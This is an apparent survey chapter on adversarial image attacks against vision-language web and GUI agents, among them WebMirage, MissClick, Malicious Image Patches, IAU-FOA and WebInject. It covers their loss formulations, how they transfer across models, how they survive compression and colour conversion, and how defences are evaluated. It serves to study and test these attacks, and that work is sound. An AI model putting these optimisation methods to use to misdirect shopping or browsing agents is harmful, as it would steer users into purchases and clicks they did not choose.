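Han and colleagues' WebMirage (October 2026) attacks agents that choose from a list of labelled elements. The attacker controls one picture, such as a product photo, and wants the agent to click the item it belongs to. The attacker can use the model's weights and the agent's code to prepare the picture, but can't change it afterwards. Like Chameleon's, the picture has to work for unknown requests and page layouts.

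Suppose the attacker's product is item 3 on the training screenshot, and the attacker trains its picture to make the model write "click 3". On the next visitor's page, that product is item 7 and item 3 belongs to a competitor. If the attack works perfectly, the model still writes "click 3", so the agent clicks the competitor's item and the attacker loses the sale.

WebMirage avoids this by describing the page in terms of role slots. A role slot is a place that serves the same purpose as the attacker's and could hold the same item. On a page of search results, each product card is a slot, but the search box isn't. Two elements belong to the same set of slots if they have the same role and roughly the same width and height. Han and colleagues labelled the roles by hand, once for each website.

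The slots make it possible to recompose the page during training. Each step goes as follows:

1. Choose a slot at random and put the altered picture there.
2. Fill the other slots with randomly chosen pictures of the same kind, such as other product photos.
3. Rebuild the agent's list of elements for this version of the page and look up the label that the altered picture now has.
4. Change the perturbation so that the model becomes more likely to choose that label.

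If k is the slot and z the set of neighbouring pictures, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimises the average, over many choices of k and z, of

L(I(k, z, δ), q_k, y_k).

Here I is the recomposed screenshot, q_k is the user's request with the rebuilt list, and y_k is the answer that names the picture's current label. Malicious Image Patches and Chameleon also average over many screens, but their target y is the same on all of them. In WebMirage the target changes from page to page, so a perturbation that pushed the model towards a fixed label such as 3 would be wrong most of the time. A perturbation can work on every page if it makes the model choose this item, because the model then presumably reads off the label as it would for any other choice.

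The last part of the method decides which words of the answer to train on. A full answer averages 88 tokens across the four agent set-ups, mostly reasoning that the software discards. Han and colleagues used a program-analysis tool to trace the model's text through the agent's code until it issues a browser command. Only the text that remains at the end of this path counts towards the loss, which cuts the average to 9.5 tokens. Success rose from 70.4% to 91.9%, and training took 441 passes on average, whereas training on the full answer hadn't converged after 1,500.

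#### Results on 2,250 tasks

The test used 1,710 tasks on 13 public websites, covering shops, accommodation, tutoring and home services, and another 540 in the VisualWebArena sandbox. On the public sites, the researchers swapped the picture inside their own browser and uploaded nothing. They tested four agent configurations and six VLMs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. An attack counted as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's item.

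| Agent configuration | Chameleon | WebMirage | WebMirage item chosen when irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 16.7% | 90.0% | 1.8% |
| WebVoyager | 17.9% | 85.4% | 3.0% |
| VisualWebArena, accessibility tree | 18.4% | 96.2% | 2.8% |
| VisualWebArena, set-of-marks | 16.6% | 95.8% | 2.1% |
| Average | 17.4% | 91.9% | 2.4% |

Chameleon was the strongest of the three earlier methods in the comparison, but Han and colleagues didn't test it in its original form. They replaced its target, a command to open a web address, with a click on one fixed label, and they halved its pixel budget. The 17.4% result is good evidence that a fixed label makes a poor target, but weaker evidence of how well Chameleon opens an address.

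The ablation supports the same conclusion. WebMirage still reached 70.4% when it trained on the full answer, so most of its lead over Chameleon can't come from choosing the right tokens.

The 91.9% was measured on page arrangements that the attacker had used in training. On new arrangements, SeeAct's success rate fell by 2 to 5 percentage points for shops, accommodation and tutoring, and by 5 to 8 for home services, while Chameleon's was never above 12.5%. In a more controlled test on shopping pages with four suitable products, success fell from 96.8% to 85.6% as the picture moved through three new positions, and to 80.0% when the neighbouring products were also new. These losses were much smaller than in AgentHijack, whose picture stopped working at every shifted position.

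The picture's size mattered more. The attack succeeded 97.4% of the time when the picture filled 10% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 62.8% at 2%. Small thumbnails may partly explain the low success rates on home services. Requests there also tend to depend on written details, such as a babysitter's experience, that a photo can't show.

Han and colleagues tested only tasks that the agent had completed without an attack and in which it had chosen an item other than the attacker's target. As in other studies that filter tasks this way, some switches might have happened even without an attack. Such switches are unlikely to explain a rate above 90%, but they could matter for the weaker results. The results also depend on the attacker having the right model. The images worked on closely related models but only weakly on other model families, and some image processing reduced their success.

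#### After the wrong item is selected

SeeAct also ran the public-site tasks from the user's request to the final purchase, booking or choice of provider. Across five VLMs, it clicked the attacker's item in 90.0% of runs and completed the task with that item in 86.9%. Of the 265 runs that stopped between the click and the final step, a login page stopped 43.4%, a pop-up 31.7% and a network failure 15.5%. The agent strayed from the task on its own in only 9.4%.

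Few of these obstacles would protect a real user. Someone who lets an agent shop for them has probably already logged in, which would remove the most common obstacle. The agent did not reconsider its choice in the later steps, although it still had access to the user's request.

### Why 91.9% and 20.3% don't belong on the same scale

The results do not show that WebMirage is more than four times as effective as AgentHijack, because the two attacks require very different actions from the agent. WebMirage succeeds when the agent picks a different element from a list than it otherwise would, and several items on the page may suit the request equally well. The agent's command can be as short as a click and a label. For AgentHijack to succeed, the agent must type a complete command unrelated to the request, without a mistake and in the right window, on a machine that allows the change.

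The figures also measure different stages of an attack. WebMirage's 91.9% is for clicks, while AgentHijack's 20.3% is for changes that were still there at the end of the run. WebMirage's closest equivalent is the 86.9% for completed purchases and bookings, which covers only SeeAct. The denominators differ too. Han and colleagues left out tasks that the agent couldn't do without an attack, while Liu and colleagues kept all 120 cases for every backend, including backends whose agent may have been too unreliable to finish anything. The models and image sizes also differ, and AgentHijack had twice the pixel budget.

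The attacks fail at different rates after the model's answer because their goals differ. Once SeeAct had clicked the attacker's item, about 97% of runs finished, because the remaining steps were the ones the user had asked for, but with the wrong product. In AgentHijack, 43% of the accepted commands changed the machine. The agent there had to stop its task and complete a different one correctly, and agents of this size often fail even at the task the user gave them.

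## Testing whether an attack works on other models

Almost every gradient-based attack described so far used the target model's weights. Outsiders don't have a commercial agent's weights, so they have to compute the altered image on another model and hope it also misleads the agent. A transfer test measures how often this works.

### How to run the test

The tester computes the change on a source model and saves the altered image. Without adjusting it further, the tester then gives the image to a second model that was not used in the computation, with that model's own prompt, resizing and coordinate format. As before, the tester should count only tasks that the second model solves on the clean screenshot.

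Two other figures help readers interpret the result. One is the success rate when the tester computes the same attack directly on the second model, which is usually the upper limit. The other is how often random noise makes the second model fail, which gives the minimum for comparison.

The tested model can influence the attack in ways that are easy to overlook. An attacker may compute one image on several models together and then report its success on those same models. This shows that one image can fool several known models, which is useful to an attacker, but it doesn't show that the attack transfers to a model that wasn't used to compute it. A tester may also try several attack settings on the supposedly unseen model and publish the one that works best. The settings are then chosen from the tested model's results, even though each image was fixed before it was tested.

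Whether an attack works on another model also depends on how closely the two models are related. Developers often build new models by training an existing one further, so two models with different names may have nearly the same visual encoder.

### MissClick between two related models

Ran and Zhao tested the MissClick images they made on OS-Atlas against UGround, and those they made on UGround against OS-Atlas, without further optimisation. They did the same with the older objectives. The table's third column gives the rate on the same tasks when they computed the attack on the tested model itself.

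| Attack | Source → tested model | Computed on the tested model | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| MissClick, untargeted | OS-Atlas → UGround | 72.93% | 17.01% |
| Embedding distance, untargeted | OS-Atlas → UGround | 42.21% | 14.16% |
| MissClick, untargeted | UGround → OS-Atlas | 75.07% | 38.56% |
| Embedding distance, untargeted | UGround → OS-Atlas | 58.45% | 54.72% |
| MissClick, targeted | OS-Atlas → UGround | 62.67% | 3.37% |
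| Whole-answer cross-entropy, targeted | OS-Atlas → UGround | 15.61% | 1.75% |
| MissClick, targeted | UGround → OS-Atlas | 44.86% | 8.71% |
| Whole-answer cross-entropy, targeted | UGround → OS-Atlas | 13.13% | 4.16% |

The strongest attack on a known model doesn't always transfer best. When attacks computed on UGround were tested on OS-Atlas, the embedding attack's success rate was 16 points higher than MissClick's. That rate was within 4 points of what the embedding attack achieved when computed on OS-Atlas directly, and it was higher than the attack's rate on UGround itself. MissClick adapts its changes to the digits one model is about to output, whereas the embedding attack disturbs the visual encoder, which both models inherited from Qwen2-VL.

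But the shared ancestor can't be the whole explanation, because the embedding attack kept only a third of its strength in the opposite direction. OS-Atlas is easier to disrupt in general, which accounts for some of the difference, but Ran and Zhao don't explain the rest. Someone who tested only one direction could have concluded that the embedding attack barely transfers or that it transfers almost completely, depending on the direction.

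Ordinary fragility probably accounts for little of the 38.56%, since Zhao and colleagues found that random noise and blur had little effect on OS-Atlas.

Targeted attacks transferred poorly in both directions. MissClick's published rates correspond to 27 hits in 801 tasks on UGround and 67 in 769 on OS-Atlas. The older method, whole-answer cross-entropy, had 14 and 32 hits. MissClick therefore roughly doubled the hit rate on both models, but the difference on UGround was only 13 tasks. Some of the hits may also be luck, since a click that misses the correct element sometimes lands on the attacker's chosen one by chance. Scoring the transferred untargeted images against the same targets would show how often this happens.

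These two models should be a fairly easy case for the attacker because they derive from the same earlier model, are the same size and use the same coordinate scale. The results are therefore no reason to expect MissClick to steer a commercial model whose design is unknown.

### One image for three models, and a fourth

Meta publishes Llama 3.2 Vision in two sizes, 11 and 90 billion parameters, each as a pre-trained model and as one trained further to follow instructions. Aichberger and colleagues computed one Malicious Image Patch on three of these versions at once, using all but the larger pre-trained version. The patch, made for the desktop background, took about 74,000 optimisation steps, compared with about 20,000 for a patch made for one model.

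The patch produced the attacker's full output in at least nine out of ten cases on the three models it was made for, even at a sampling temperature of 1.0. That held for requests and desktops that the researchers had not used in the optimisation. The patch failed on the remaining version, the pre-trained 90-billion-parameter model, where it made the attacker's output only slightly more likely.

It is hard to think of a more similar model to leave out than the fourth, which has the same size as one of the three and the same type of training as another. But the test was also strict, because all 33 tokens of the output had to be right. If the patch made each token the model's top choice 90% of the time, independently of the others, the full output would appear only about 3% of the time. An image can therefore influence an unseen model and still score zero.

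The failure is consistent with earlier work that Aichberger and colleagues cite. Schaeffer and colleagues found that adversarial images made using VLMs with pre-trained visual encoders didn't work on other models. Rando and colleagues found the same for early-fusion models, which take in image and text as one stream of tokens.

Aichberger and colleagues' patches often worked with an unfamiliar screen parser, but the VLM reading the patch stayed the same, so this didn't test whether the attack works on other VLMs. Researchers who claim that an attack "transfers to other agents" should state which component changed.

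An attacker who can guess which open models people use may not need transfer, because they can optimise the attack against those models jointly. Joint optimisation takes more computation, but the attacker has to do it only once. It doesn't help against a model whose weights the attacker has never had.

### WebMirage within and across model families

The attack in Han and colleagues' WebMirage has an easier goal: making the agent choose the attacker's item from a labelled list. The researchers computed each picture on one open model, then tested it unchanged on other models. They use "lineage" to mean a group of models that largely share an encoder and image processing.

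| Source model | Tested model | Same lineage? | Attacker's item clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | CogAgent | Yes | 93.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | Yes | 92.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | Yes | 89.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | Yes | 88.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VILA | Yes | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | Yes | 81.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | No | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Mini-Gemini | No | 18.6% |
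| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | No | 15.0% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | No | 4.5% |

The altered screenshots worked almost as well on other models from the same lineage, with success rates of at least 81%, so updating an agent to the next version of the same model may not remove the weakness. Between lineages, success rates were at most 24%. These results cover only ten pairs of models, all of them open, so they don't establish a general rule.

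Han and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the attacker's command, whether or not the model wrote it. They used the negative log-likelihood, which falls as the command becomes more probable. It fell for every model tested, and on OpenFlamingo it dropped from 1.305 to 0.392. If these are averages per token, the typical probability of a token in the command rose from about 27% to 68%. The agent still clicked the attacker's item in only 23.8% of cases. Much of a short command is the same whichever item the model picks, so a high average can hide a low probability for the one token that matters, the item's label.

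This measure helps distinguish an image that has no influence from one that narrowly fails. If the likelihood rises but the model makes no wrong clicks, the tester has less reason to be reassured, because a better attack might succeed. The measure requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

WebMirage transferred to other models in the same lineage far better than either of the previous attacks. One reason may be that the model only has to select an item, so small differences in how two models write numbers don't matter. Another may be that Han and colleagues train the picture on many page arrangements and requests, which makes changes that work only by coincidence less likely. MissClick, by contrast, computes a new perturbation for every screenshot and instruction. The studies differ in too many other ways to tell which reason matters more.

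### Do the decoy icons reveal a shared weakness?

Yang and colleagues developed one set of decoy icons on UI-TARS-1.5-7B and another on GUI-Owl-7B, then tested both sets on 19 models. The two sets had almost the same effect. After five rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the correct element in 22.24% of tasks with the first set and 21.91% with the second. The difference was about one or two percentage points on most models and never more than four.

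Yang and colleagues conclude that the icons exploit ambiguities that confuse all these models. They argue that if the icons had exploited a quirk of UI-TARS, they should have worked best on that model.

But Qwen3-VL-Plus proposed the icons for both sets, using the same list of strategies, the same pool of pictures and the same rules about what it could add. It made its first-round proposals before either source model had clicked anything, so the two sets were bound to perform about equally at that point. In later rounds, the source model's clicks mainly determined which of three altered screens the next proposals would build on. If that choice has little effect, the sets will remain alike regardless of the source models' weaknesses.

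Several of the published results favour this second explanation. Each model missed slightly more often with the set developed on the other model. UI-TARS missed 32.99% of the time with its own set and 34.43% with the other, and GUI-Owl missed 50.96% with its own and 51.65% with the other. Perturbations tailored to their source model would normally be less effective on another model. Changing the proposing model also had a much larger effect than changing the source model. The miss rate on these two models varied by 9 to 18 points across four proposers, but changed by at most 4.4 points when the source was switched.

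The results weakly suggest that the source model matters. After a first miss, each model clicked the added icons slightly more often with its own set than with the other's (22.73% against 20.00% for UI-TARS, and 15.95% against 15.48% for GUI-Owl). Both models are based on Qwen2.5-VL, so they are a poor choice of sources for showing that a weakness is universal.

The decoys may still transfer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a closed model from another company, and random icons made it miss in only about 3% of tasks. The icons proposed by each of the four models, which come from four companies, also misled both open models clearly more often than random icons did. This is better evidence that models share a weakness to lookalikes than the agreement between the two sets is. However, the rates count up to 15 attempts on each task, even for models that played no part in developing the icons.

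A simple experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the proposals but randomly choosing which of the three screens goes on to the next round. If the miss rates stay the same, the source model was contributing nothing, and the near-equal results are weak evidence about what models have in common.

### Closed models and ordinary photographs

Attacks transfer to closed models much more successfully on photographs. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called IAU-FOA. The method starts with two pictures, such as a photograph of a cat and one of a bus, and alters the cat picture slightly so that a commercial model will describe a bus.

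The attack uses five open encoders as surrogates (stand-ins) for the commercial model, whose internals aren't accessible. Three are versions of CLIP, and the others are DINOv2, which was trained only on images, and the small VLM InternVL3-1B. The perturbation should bring the altered image's features close to the target image's features in all five encoders. Features that such different encoders share are more likely to matter in the commercial model too.

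For each surrogate, the loss has two parts:

(1 − cos(g, g*)) + 2 · Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · (1 − cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)).

The first part compares the whole pictures. The vectors g and g* are the surrogate's overall features for the altered and target pictures, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The second part compares details. The method sorts the small squares of each picture into ten groups with similar features. In the target picture, one group might be windows, another wheels and another road. The average features of each group are xᵢ for the altered picture and yⱼ for the target.

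The weights Pᵢⱼ determine which groups to match. They come from optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving quantities from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible, which here means minimizing the total difference between matched features. The standard version requires every group to be matched completely, even if the other picture contains nothing like it. Jia and colleagues relax this requirement for groups without a good counterpart, because a forced match may reflect a quirk of one surrogate model.

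The attack then runs for 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each step averages over five copies of the picture, with random colour shifts and brightness from a quarter to four times the original, so the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel values. The attack gives more weight to the surrogate models on which the match has recently improved most.

#### How they count a success

The tested model is asked to describe the altered picture and the target picture separately, in no more than 25 words each. GPT-4o then rates how similar the two descriptions are. A rating of at least 0.5 counts as a success and means roughly that both descriptions have the same subject.

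Jia and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of five commercial models in August 2026. The table compares IAU-FOA with MPCAttack, the earlier method with the best average.

| Model | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |
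| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% |

Accidental matches between descriptions can't explain these rates. On six slightly older commercial models, the weakest method in the comparison succeeded in 0.1% of cases, so models almost never describe two unrelated photographs similarly.

IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% on those six older models, but Jia and colleagues had also used them to choose settings such as the number of groups. In a trial on 100 pairs, changing the number of groups alone moved the average between 79.3% and 85.5%. The five newer models weren't part of that selection, so the 66.7% on those models is the better estimate of how well the attack works on a model that the attacker has never tried.

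The standard of success is fairly lenient. A description counts if it gets the intended subject right, even if it gets most of the details wrong and also mentions the original subject. A stricter test, like that of Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, would also require the model to deny that the original object is there.

### From photographs to screens

In the photograph tests, the attacker controls the entire input, a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. On a screen, the same picture would be surrounded by text, buttons and other pictures, so 66.7% is not a reliable estimate of the chance of misdirecting a commercial GUI agent. Wu and colleagues' altered pictures, also computed on CLIP models, succeeded only 10% of the time when GPT-4o worked from the screenshot alone. Both the attack and the model are now old, but the experiment tested a transferred perturbation on a closed model reading a web page.

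The output also has to be more specific. Many sentences describe a bus, and any of them will do, but a click on a chosen element has to land in a region that covered 0.8% of the screen in the median MissClick task, and a Malicious Image Patch has to produce one exact string. Feature matching has no obvious way to specify either output, because it needs a target picture and no picture represents an instruction such as "click at (437, 612)". An attacker could perhaps use a screenshot in which the requested button is somewhere else, but none of the studies discussed here tests this.

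The method seems better suited to making an agent misidentify what a picture shows. A seller could try to alter a photograph of a cheap kettle so that an agent mistakes it for a more expensive one. An agent shopping for the expensive model might then choose the seller's listing. The attacker doesn't need to supply coordinates or a command, because the agent works out where to click. The listing's title and price would still contradict the picture, and correct text on the page made such attacks less successful in Wu and colleagues' tests.

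The low transfer rates on screens are weak evidence of safety, because those attacks were not designed primarily for transfer. MissClick uses one source model and no altered copies. On photographs, success depended heavily on the method. Against the same six commercial models, with the same surrogates and pixel budget, success rates ranged from 0.1% for the weakest method to 75.0% for IAU-FOA, with M-Attack at 34.8% and MPCAttack at 58.9%. Removing the brightness and colour changes from IAU-FOA lowered its success rate by 18 points in the 100-pair trial, and removing the matching of details lowered it by 16. A screen attack with similar features might do considerably better than MissClick, or it might still fail because the output has to be so exact.

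A direct test could use the same five surrogates to alter one product photograph, place it on a shop page and give a closed model the full screenshot. The tester would ask the model to describe the photograph, then to choose a product by its label, and finally to give coordinates. Each request would be repeated with the clean photograph and with random noise. If the description changes but the choice doesn't, the photograph results are weak evidence about agents. If the choice changes too, keeping a model's weights secret protects a shopping agent much less than the MissClick results suggest.

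## Testing whether an attack survives rendering, resizing and compression

In most of the transfer tests, the second model received the exact pixels the tester had computed. On a live page, several programs process the image before the model receives it, and some change its pixels more than the attack did. If an attack fails there, these changes may have damaged it, in which case the tester learns little about the model.

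### From the uploaded file to the model

| Stage | What happens | Effect on a fine pixel pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | Software rounds every value to a whole number | Changes below half a level disappear |
| Upload | The site may shrink the picture and recompress it | Neighbouring pixels blend, and weak detail disappears |
| Page layout | The browser scales the picture to fit its slot, the zoom level and the screen | More blending, and often a new position |
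| Cropping | The window shows only part of the page | Part of the pattern may be missing |
| Colour conversion | The computer adapts the colours to the monitor | Changes become larger or smaller, on a slightly different background |
| The agent | It resizes the screenshot and may compress it | More blending, and a new division into image patches |

Few attacks go through every stage. An attacker who owns the page can skip the upload, and an agent on a virtual machine may have no monitor to adapt colours for.

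### How blending and rounding remove a change

Suppose part of a picture is plain grey, with every pixel at 128, and the attacker raises and lowers alternate pixels by 16 in a chessboard pattern. If the site halves the picture's width and height, each new pixel is the average of four old ones, so its value is (144 + 112 + 112 + 144) / 4 = 128 and the perturbation disappears. If the attacker had instead raised all four pixels by 16, the average would be 144 and the whole change would survive. A random pattern of changes of 16 would partly survive, shrinking to a typical size of 8.

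Blur works in a similar way. The version that Ran and Zhao tested replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 3 × 3 square around it. This blur would shrink the chessboard from 16 levels to about 0.15, which rounds to zero, and a random pattern to about 6. An evenly shifted area would change only at its edges.

Even a tiny enlargement can erase parts of a pixel pattern. When Qwen2.5-VL stretches a screenshot from 1920 to 1932 pixels wide, most new pixels fall between two old ones. At 12 places across the screen, they fall almost exactly halfway, and a pattern of alternating columns cancels out there.

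JPEG compression removes detail by rounding. It splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from an even tone to a fine chequerboard. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size, which is generally larger for finer patterns, and rounds the result. At quality 75, the usual steps for brightness range from 5 to 61.

JPEG stores a wave with a strength of 100 and a step of 50 as 2, which is 100 divided by 50. If an attack raises the strength to 120, the result is 2.4, which still rounds to 2, so the change vanishes. If the attack raises it to 130, the result is 2.6, which rounds to 3. The wave then has a strength of 150 in the displayed picture, so the attacker's change has grown from 30 to 50.

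On plain grey, a random pattern that shifts each pixel's brightness by 16 gives every wave a typical strength of 16. About 88% of these waves round to zero with a step of 50, compared with about 12% with a step of 5. Compression at this quality therefore removes most of the finest detail and keeps most of the coarse detail.

Colour conversion is different because it treats each pixel separately. If it turns 128 into 120 and 144 into 134, a change of 16 shrinks only slightly, to 14, but the background is now eight levels darker than the attacker prepared for.

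### What happened to MissClick and PRAC

Ran and Zhao applied JPEG compression at quality 75, or a slight blur, to both their finished MissClick images and the clean screenshots. They had not accounted for either change when creating the attack.

| Model and processing | Clean accuracy | Untargeted ASR | Targeted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, none | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
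| OS-Atlas, blur | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| UGround, none | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| UGround, JPEG | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
| UGround, blur | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

Targeted attacks lost the most effectiveness. On UGround, blur cut the number of hits from 502 to 18 in 801 tasks. This is about what one would expect, since a weakened perturbation may still push the click off a button but is unlikely to move it onto one particular element.

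Some of the remaining untargeted successes aren't due to the attack. JPEG compression alone reduced OS-Atlas's correct answers by a net 63, nearly 6% of the 1,071 tasks in the attack test. At least that many tasks would have failed without any perturbation, so the attack probably accounts for no more than about 14 of the 19.61 points. The same correction for UGround is less than one point.

JPEG compression at quality 75 nearly eliminated the effect of PRAC, the attack that draws attention to a seller's photo. According to Lin and colleagues, who cite the original experiments, its success rate on Qwen3-VL fell from 93.3% to 21.6%, close to the 19.5% rate at which the model chose the unaltered product. When Seip and Hein included JPEG in the optimization, the success rate rose to 53.3% on the same model and the same kind of page, recovering 44% of the loss.

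Seip and Hein doubt that such processing is a practical defence, partly because JPEG and blur change pixels by far more than the attacker's 8/255. The partial recovery is a better reason for doubt than the size of the change, because a defender can alter the image heavily as long as the agent can still read it.

### Optimizing over random transformations

An attacker who expects the picture to change can look for one perturbation that works on average across the likely changes. The usual name for this is expectation over transformation. If x is the clean picture, δ the perturbation and t a randomly chosen transformation, the attacker minimises the average over t of

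L(t(x + δ)),

while δ stays within the budget. As with a picture trained on many screens, each round uses a few random draws, here of settings such as a compression quality and a scaling factor. The budget applies to the picture before processing, because that is the version the attacker controls.

Suppose an attacker can combine a chessboard pattern of strength a with a uniform shift of strength b, where a + b can be at most 16. On the unprocessed picture, the attack's effect is 3a + 2b, and the model errs if the effect reaches 30. Blurring the picture removes the chessboard pattern and reduces the effect to 2b.

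An attacker who ignores blur puts the entire change into the chessboard, which has an effect of 48 without blur and zero with it. If blur happens half the time, the average effect is 1.5a + 2b, so the attacker should put the entire change into the even shift instead. This gives an effect of 32 with or without blur, a third less than the chessboard's effect on the original picture.

A perturbation that does well on nine common transformations may never work on a tenth, and an average would hide this, so a tester should report the success rate for each transformation separately. Results also depend on which transformations the attacker trained on. Lin and colleagues trained some of their perturbations to withstand random compression, rescaling, noise and blur. These cover much of what a website does to an uploaded image, but they don't include a change of position.

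Rounding interferes with PGD because a slightly different input usually rounds to the same output. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction for changing the image. Attackers instead compute the slope using a smooth approximation of the real operation. Standard machine-learning software already includes one for resizing. The approximation is only for finding the perturbation, and the final test has to use the real operation.

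### WebInject: from page pixels to screenshot pixels

*WebInject* deals with the colour conversion. The attacker owns the website or has taken it over, and can alter the whole page. The attacker wants the agent to output one chosen action, usually a click at given coordinates.

The paper starts from the premise that a screenshot may not contain the colour values that the browser computed. Each type of monitor has a colour profile, a file that describes how it displays colours, and the computer converts the page's colours accordingly. According to the paper, the screenshot records the converted values, so the same page gives different screenshots on different monitors.

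For a monitor d, let I_d be the page's pixels, M_d the colour conversion and r the agent's resizing. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises the sum, over likely requests p, monitors d and histories of earlier actions H, of

−log P(a | p, r(M_d(I_d + δ)), H),

where a is the chosen action. This has the same structure as expectation over transformation, but the transformations are a known list of monitors.

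PGD can't compute gradients through the colour conversion, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate it for each monitor. They added random perturbations to page pixels and ran the real conversion, which gave 16,240 pairs of images from before and after conversion. The network is a U-Net, and its output image is the same size as its input. An attacker doesn't need the monitors, because many manufacturers' colour profiles are public and software can apply them.

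Monitors also differ in size. One example page measured 3200 × 1556 pixels on a 24-inch iMac and 3840 × 1916 on a 27-inch LG monitor. A perturbation meant to work on both must stay within the area they share, which is about 68% of the larger page.

#### Results on five models

The test used real and computer-generated pages of five kinds, such as blogs and shops. The researchers wrote ten requests for each page with the help of a language model and made up histories of three to five random actions. They computed the attack with one set of histories and tested it with another. The budget was 16/255, and PGD ran for 2,500 rounds, 25 times as many as in MissClick.

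For comparison, they computed a perturbation on the screenshot, as in earlier attacks, and added it to the page without allowing for the colour conversion. They also tried four kinds of pop-up.

| Model | Best pop-up | Computed on the screenshot | WebInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 14.7% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 9.5% | 0.0% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 34.5% | 0.0% | 97.2% |
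| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.2% | 0.0% | 97.2% |

When the request was a rewording of the one used in the optimization, the attack still succeeded between 87.1% and 95.9% of the time across all models and sets of pages. On Phi-4, attacks aimed at other actions, such as dragging, typing and scrolling, succeeded at least 97.6% of the time.

The zeros in the middle column may understate the perturbation's effect, because an attack counted only if the agent wrote the exact target action. A click one unit away from the chosen coordinates was a failure, so the perturbation may have moved many clicks without producing a success. Counting clicks near the target would show whether it did. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the colour conversion. To do that, the researchers would need to run WebInject with only the imitation network changed.

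Results from another attack, AgentHijack, suggest that colour conversion doesn't always make an attack fail. Liu and colleagues trained their image on screenshots and describe no adjustment for colour profiles. After a real browser displayed the image, agents still produced the attacker's intended action in 47% of cases. However, the agents ran on virtual machines, where the conversion may have been weaker or absent. A tester can check for conversion by displaying a page of known colours and comparing them with the values in the screenshot.

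WebInject's main results also cover fewer conditions than its formula. They come from one monitor, the LG, and success fell slightly as the researchers added others, up to five in total, two of them simulated. The formula sums over many requests, but the paper describes testing a perturbation made for one page, one request and one action. Its results for reworded requests are therefore a better guide to how the attack would perform when the user's request can't be predicted. The target was a random point on the page, which might be blank. When Dai and colleagues reproduced the attack in a different agent, it did far worse on the same Llama model.

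*WebInject* accounts for colour conversion and resizing in a browser that fills the screen, but not for JPEG compression or page zoom. The 97% result therefore doesn't apply to an agent that compresses its screenshots before sending them to a model.

### A shift in position

The visual encoder divides the screen along a fixed grid, so moving a picture can change which of its pixels are grouped into the same token. On Qwen3-VL, one visual token covers 32 × 32 pixels. If the picture moves 16 pixels to the right, each token inside it covers half the contents of one previous token and half the contents of its neighbour. If the picture moves 32 pixels, the tokens have the same contents in new positions. These distances are measured after the agent resizes the screenshot.

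The AgentHijack picture succeeded in 11 of 12 cases at its trained position and in none of 96 at nearby ones. Liu and colleagues had trained it at one fixed position on each type of page, so the optimization didn't favour a pattern that would work elsewhere. PRAC and WebMirage trained their pictures in several positions, and those pictures kept most of their success when moved among slots. The AgentHijack failures therefore reflect its training method and aren't evidence that moving pictures around a page would stop an attacker who expects it. Training on a few slots also has limits, because scrolling can put a picture at hundreds of different heights.

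To find out why a shift stops the attack, a tester could move the picture by exactly the width of one token, then by half that width. If only the half-token shift stops the attack, the cause is how the grid divides the pattern. If both shifts stop it, the attack also depends on the picture's position on the screen.

### Telling a fragile attack from a robust model

Liu and colleagues name rendering, cropping, compression and small layout changes as general causes of failure on live pages, but don't measure the effect of each separately. They controlled both websites, so the picture probably wasn't recompressed the way uploads to a social network are.

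A tester can separate these causes by capturing the page twice, once with the clean picture and once with the altered one, and subtracting the first screenshot from the second. The difference is the perturbation that reached the agent. If it is close to zero, the model was never properly tested. If it is nearly intact and the attack still fails, the cause is more likely the picture's position, the rest of the page or the model.

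A test of any processing step needs three attack results: the original attack without the step, the same images after the step, and new images computed with the step included. For PRAC, the first two results alone would have suggested that compression solves the problem. Clean screenshots need the same processing, as in the MissClick test. MissClick hasn't yet been tested with images computed to account for the processing, and Ran and Zhao say their figures don't establish robustness against an attacker who prepares for it.

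The third result can also be too low. The smooth imitation of JPEG may differ from real JPEG compression, which a tester can check by comparing the imitation's output with real compressed images. The optimization may also need more rounds because the loss now changes with every random draw, and a tester can check this by running the attack for longer. If the success rate is still rising when the run ends, it understates what an attacker could achieve.

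## Judging defences by robustness and cost

Testing a defence only on existing attack images can make it look much stronger than it is, as PRAC's results with compression show. A more useful test measures the agent's accuracy under attack, its accuracy when the attacker knows the defence, the accuracy it loses on clean screens, and the added delay.

Attack success rate (ASR) alone is not enough to judge a defence, because an agent that refuses every task never clicks the attacker's button and so has an ASR of zero. Comparing two defences also requires settings that reduce performance on clean screenshots equally, since a harsh setting can block more attacks than a gentler method by destroying more of the picture.

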